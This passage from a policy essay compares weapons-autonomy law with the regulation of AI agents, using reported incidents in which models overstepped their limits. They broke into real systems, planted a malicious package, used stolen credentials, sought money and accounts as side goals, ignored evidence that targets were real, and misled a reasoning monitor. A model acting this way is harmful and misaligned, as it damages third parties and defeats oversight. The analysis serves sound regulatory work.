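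In the more complicated Mythos 5 case, people chose the machine that held the secret. Nobody chose the 15 systems that installed the software, because a malicious package in a public repository, like a mine in a road, affects whoever comes across it. The model then chose to use credentials from one of the 15. Only this last step resembles selecting a target in the Geneva sense, so a rule limited to selection would have missed the malicious package that made it possible.

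The instructions set almost no **mission parameters**. Anthropic reports that none of them specified which systems were in scope or limited where the models could search. The models were told that there was no internet access, but they were not forbidden to use it. Similarly, an officer who tells a drone's crew that there are no villages in the valley has not forbidden them to fire on one. Once the description turned out to be false, nothing in the instructions kept the models inside the exercise.

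The directive would require a weapon in that position to stop or ask its operator. The models had nobody to ask during a run, and some tried to stop the task. The early Opus 4.6 could not stop it, which would be a serious design fault in a weapon.

**Was it an "unintended engagement"?** The directive uses this term for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It doesn't legally apply here, because a company's software test is not a military operation and the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities. But all four cases qualify in the ordinary sense of the term. It depends only on what people intended, so it fits even though Opus 4.7 attacked the company deliberately, if a model can act deliberately.

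It also groups very different failures together. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems that they mistook for simulated ones. It withdrew that account in September, after finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm.

Part of its evidence came from an experiment similar to the one with the mouse. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs, changed the evidence they saw and watched whether their actions changed. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after seeing clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model usually continued, so its decision to stop in the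 original run may have been chance.

A regulator can learn more from these results than from the word "unintended". They suggest that authorisation affected what Opus 4.7 did, while the likelihood of real harm made little difference to Mythos 5. Testing the munition with a higher threshold or a smaller area could similarly show what it responds to, but engineers usually know that already because they set the threshold when they designed it.

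### What carries over

The practice most worth copying from weapons law is naming the function that causes concern. The term "autonomous agent" covers both a program that rearranges a calendar and one that breaks into databases. A rule modelled on paragraph 25 could instead cover an AI system that, once started, can select and enter a restricted computer system without a person choosing the target. The rule would not apply where people had named the specific computer system and its owner had agreed.

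The rule would not apply if a security firm told an agent to probe three of a client's servers. It would apply if the firm told the agent to find and enter any weak server on a network of 10,000, just as paragraph 25 covers a munition sent to find any tank in a district. That work might still be legitimate, so a duty to test and supervise the agent would be more sensible than a ban. A search engine that reads public pages would fall outside the rule because it doesn't bypass any restriction. The malicious package would need a separate clause covering software that an agent releases to strangers.

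In a security test, the owner's agreement determines what may be targeted, as the rule of distinction does in war. A tank is a military objective regardless of its owner's wishes, but a server is a proper target for a security test only if someone with the right to authorize the test has agreed to it. Opus 4.7 almost never checked for this authorization.

Regulators can also borrow the capability test if they test the agent with the tools and connections it will have in use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model may have a very different profile in a different environment. On their scale, an agent with middling power would have gone from 2 to about 4 when it found the open connection, even though the model hadn't changed.

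It is easier to test what a model *can* do than what it *will* do. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A munition's seeker may mistake a plywood tank for a real one, but it doesn't infer that the whole battle is an exercise and attack more readily as a result. A model might, so a 30% rate in a trial could mean a much lower rate in reality, or possibly a higher one if the model has learned to behave well when it suspects a test.

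People who give an agent a task should record what they have specified, as officers do with mission parameters. For the security tests, a list of permitted addresses and an instruction to stop on reaching anything else would have been short and easy to write. They would have let investigators distinguish a model that broke its limits from one that had none, though they would not have guaranteed good behaviour from Mythos 5.

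AI agents, like weapons, can be reviewed again after a change. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover a specific model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. For example, letting an agent alter a database would require a renewal, though a minor update could get a quicker one. The open internet connection would have invalidated such a certificate, but nobody knew about the connection. The outside body would therefore have to inspect the environment as well as the developer's description of it.

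### Where the comparison breaks down

A weapon has a moment of engagement, so lawyers can ask what people knew beforehand, and designers can put a barrier just before it. An AI agent may do harm through hundreds of steps, most of them ordinary, such as publishing software or logging in with a password. In a 34-hour run, it can be hard to say which step was the attack, and an approver who saw each step separately might have allowed nearly all of them.

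General agents also form goals that nobody gave them, as steps towards the goal they were given. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account. The account required an email address, so it tried to get a phone number to set one up, and looked for money to get the number. Engineers can list a munition's few intermediate steps, such as climbing or turning, in a table of permitted transitions, but they could not list every step that might help a model retrieve a secret.

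An observer may not be able to tell such a step from a final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate thing, it will score at least as high for pursuing the intermediate thing as for pursuing the outcome. If a model could get the secret only through an account, for example, it would score at least as high for pursuing the account. Regulators can therefore restrict the intermediate step, such as acquiring money, without knowing the agent's final goal. But the restriction would also interfere with agents that people have asked to buy train tickets.

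The other difficulty is that a weapons reviewer judges a missile by its normal, expected use, and a general model has no such use. The skill that let Mythos 5 enter a database also helps programmers find faults before criminals do. Officials who review the model only once will learn little about what it will do for a bank or a hospital, but reviewing every use would produce millions of files. It is probably most practical to review the model for a few dangerous functions and then separately review any deployment that switches one of them on.

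Human supervision transfers less well to AI than it first appears, partly because other programs will do so much of it. Anthropic tested a set of monitors that check a model's reasoning after the event for sabotage and recklessness. They would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A tired officer may trust a munition's target list too much, but the munition doesn't produce reasoning that could mislead her in this way.

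### Are weapons too special a case?

The obvious objection is that the weapons tests worked on these incidents only because the incidents were attacks. Weapons have a few known buyers, a narrow task and long-established laws on what people may target with them. Their definitions also reflect policy choices and bargaining, such as the exclusion of mines and the wording about loss of life. Copying these definitions into a law on AI could bring in compromises that have nothing to do with how machines behave.

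This is right about the wording and about many uses of AI. A program that recommends videos, for example, never enters anything or strikes anyone, and it would be strange to ask which viewer it selected as a target. The worry is that it may push people towards extreme opinions because viewers with extreme opinions are easier to predict and click more.

Kenton and colleagues examine a proposed remedy for this, in which the program aims for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. An earlier analysis judged that design safe. They point out that engineers normally build the user model from past users' behaviour. If extreme videos shifted people's opinions differently, the data would change, then the model, and then the recommendations. The whole system therefore adapts to how it changes people's minds, so on Kenton and colleagues' account the influence is goal-directed.

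Weapons tests would not have detected that, because there is no engagement and no operator who failed to choose. Kenton and colleagues' test would be a better starting point for a regulator worried about persuasion, while a named function and a written scope would better suit one worried about break-ins. The test for persuasion is harder to run, because nobody can change how a whole population reacts to videos to see what the program does next. The regulator would have to use simulated viewers, who may not change their minds as real ones do.
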